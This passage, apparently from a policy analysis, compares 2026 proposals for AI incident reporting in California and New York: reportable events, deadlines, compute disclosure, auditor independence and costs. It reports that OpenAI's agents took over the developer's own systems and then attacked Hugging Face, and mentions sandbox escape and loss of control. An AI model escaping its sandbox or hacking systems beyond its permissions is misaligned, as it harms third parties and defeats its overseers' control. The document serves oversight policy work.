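
### Proposals since the attack on Hugging Face

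In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena proposed that states choose reportable events by how much a report would change the public's or government's understanding of risk. They suggested covering unexpected events, failures of safety or security, and signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking. Theft of a model and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. Agencies could adjust the list, since some events would become less informative once officials understood them.

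They would also ask for much more detail than the current four items. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, officials would want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long detection took and whether staff had seen similar events before. The answers would help them tell a very capable model from a badly secured test.

On 21 August, OpenAI published a narrower request to California for monitoring during training and evaluation. According to wording quoted by The Next Web, developers would watch for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls", so an attack would not have to succeed. But the definition might not cover agents that take over the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's agents did in early July before they attacked Hugging Face. It certainly would not cover the research model, because that model has attacked nobody.

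Critics questioned OpenAI's motives because it had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Calvin still welcomed the request, because many policymakers had not understood that a model can be dangerous before release. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

A panel of experts that Newsom convened in the autumn made the proposal that would reveal the most about the research model. Its recommendations, published on 18 November, include requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). That figure would probably rise sharply if the developer used its new model to run thousands of experiments. Officials would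 also need test results, because the figure would not show whether the model was doing the work well.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel also wants the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Officials could hardly enforce a cap without regular information about how much research AI was doing.

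These proposals differ on how quickly developers should report. Newsom's panel would widen incident reporting and shorten California's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Arnold and Llerena would reserve rapid reports for a few of the most severe events and give developers longer for most others, including attacks like the one on Hugging Face. They argue that staff should concentrate on containing an incident while it is happening, but they would accept a simple early notice followed by a full report. The panel's 48-hour limit would be reasonable if it applied only to such a notice, but much harder to defend for a report that answered all their questions.

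The Carnegie Endowment's report of 10 November is mainly a guide to implementing SB 53. Singer and colleagues say that how officials triage information about incidents is among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. Triage would matter more if California widened its definition, because OES would have more reports to sort.

#### Which proposals could become law

California's legislators have promised bills but cannot introduce them until 7 December. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at an Assembly hearing on SB 53 on 27 October that members would put forward a "comprehensive" package once they were back in session. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener considers SB 53's narrowness a mistake.

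Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any of these bills. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, but legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote.

Governor Hochul does not appear to have proposed a wider trigger for New York. Her administration has concentrated on preparing DIGIT to enforce the current act. DIGIT may be able to use its rule-making power, without her, to ask for standard tests in the quarterly summaries. A rule requiring near-miss reports would be riskier, because a developer could argue in court that the legislature deliberately removed most near misses from the act in March 2026.

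No federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Federal action looks less likely to fill that gap soon. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator.

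### Objections to wider reporting

Over-reporting is a serious problem for near misses. If ten developers each recorded 50 near misses a quarter and had to report each one separately, officials would receive 2,000 reports a year and could easily overlook the important ones. Developers could instead send immediate notices only for the most dangerous cases and combine the minor ones into quarterly lists, which would total 40 a year. Threshold reports create much less paperwork because a model can first cross each threshold only once.

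Developers also worry about secrecy, and wider reporting would make the state's files more attractive to thieves. A foreign intelligence service would value a collection of reports on every leading company's best internal model. States can reduce the danger by asking for less information. An official needs to know that a model can do three weeks of research and how the developer tested it, but does not need the training method. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting developers anonymize and combine some reports. That would work better for statistics on near misses than for a notice about a particular model, which officials might need to follow up.

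The cost to large developers should be modest. If a company hired ten people at $400,000 each to run the extra tests and write the reports, it would spend $4 million a year, or 0.8% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Applying the same duties to a start-up with few sales would be harder to justify, although a start-up could also build the research model.

The state's costs may be harder to meet, because reports are of little use unless someone qualified reads them. Delo reports that the main federal centre for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Arnold and Llerena recommend sharing reports with capable officials elsewhere, since most of the cost has already gone into producing the information.

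Like the forecasters' proposals, a threshold rule gives developers a reason not to test for a capability. To address this, Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments. If the law required a research test every month, a developer could not avoid the duty by skipping the test. Periodic reports would also reduce the pressure to rush assessments just before a release.

A company could still run the required test carelessly or give the model too little time to finish, which independent auditors could catch. The RAISE Act as first signed required annual outside audits, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, but the present text does not. Newsom's panel would add independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and California has already passed laws to create a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations.

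Auditors have reasons not to look too hard when the companies they examine also choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The panel therefore suggested that state officials consider assigning auditors to developers. An auditor that did not depend on the developer for its next contract could insist on testing the research model with tasks that take weeks.
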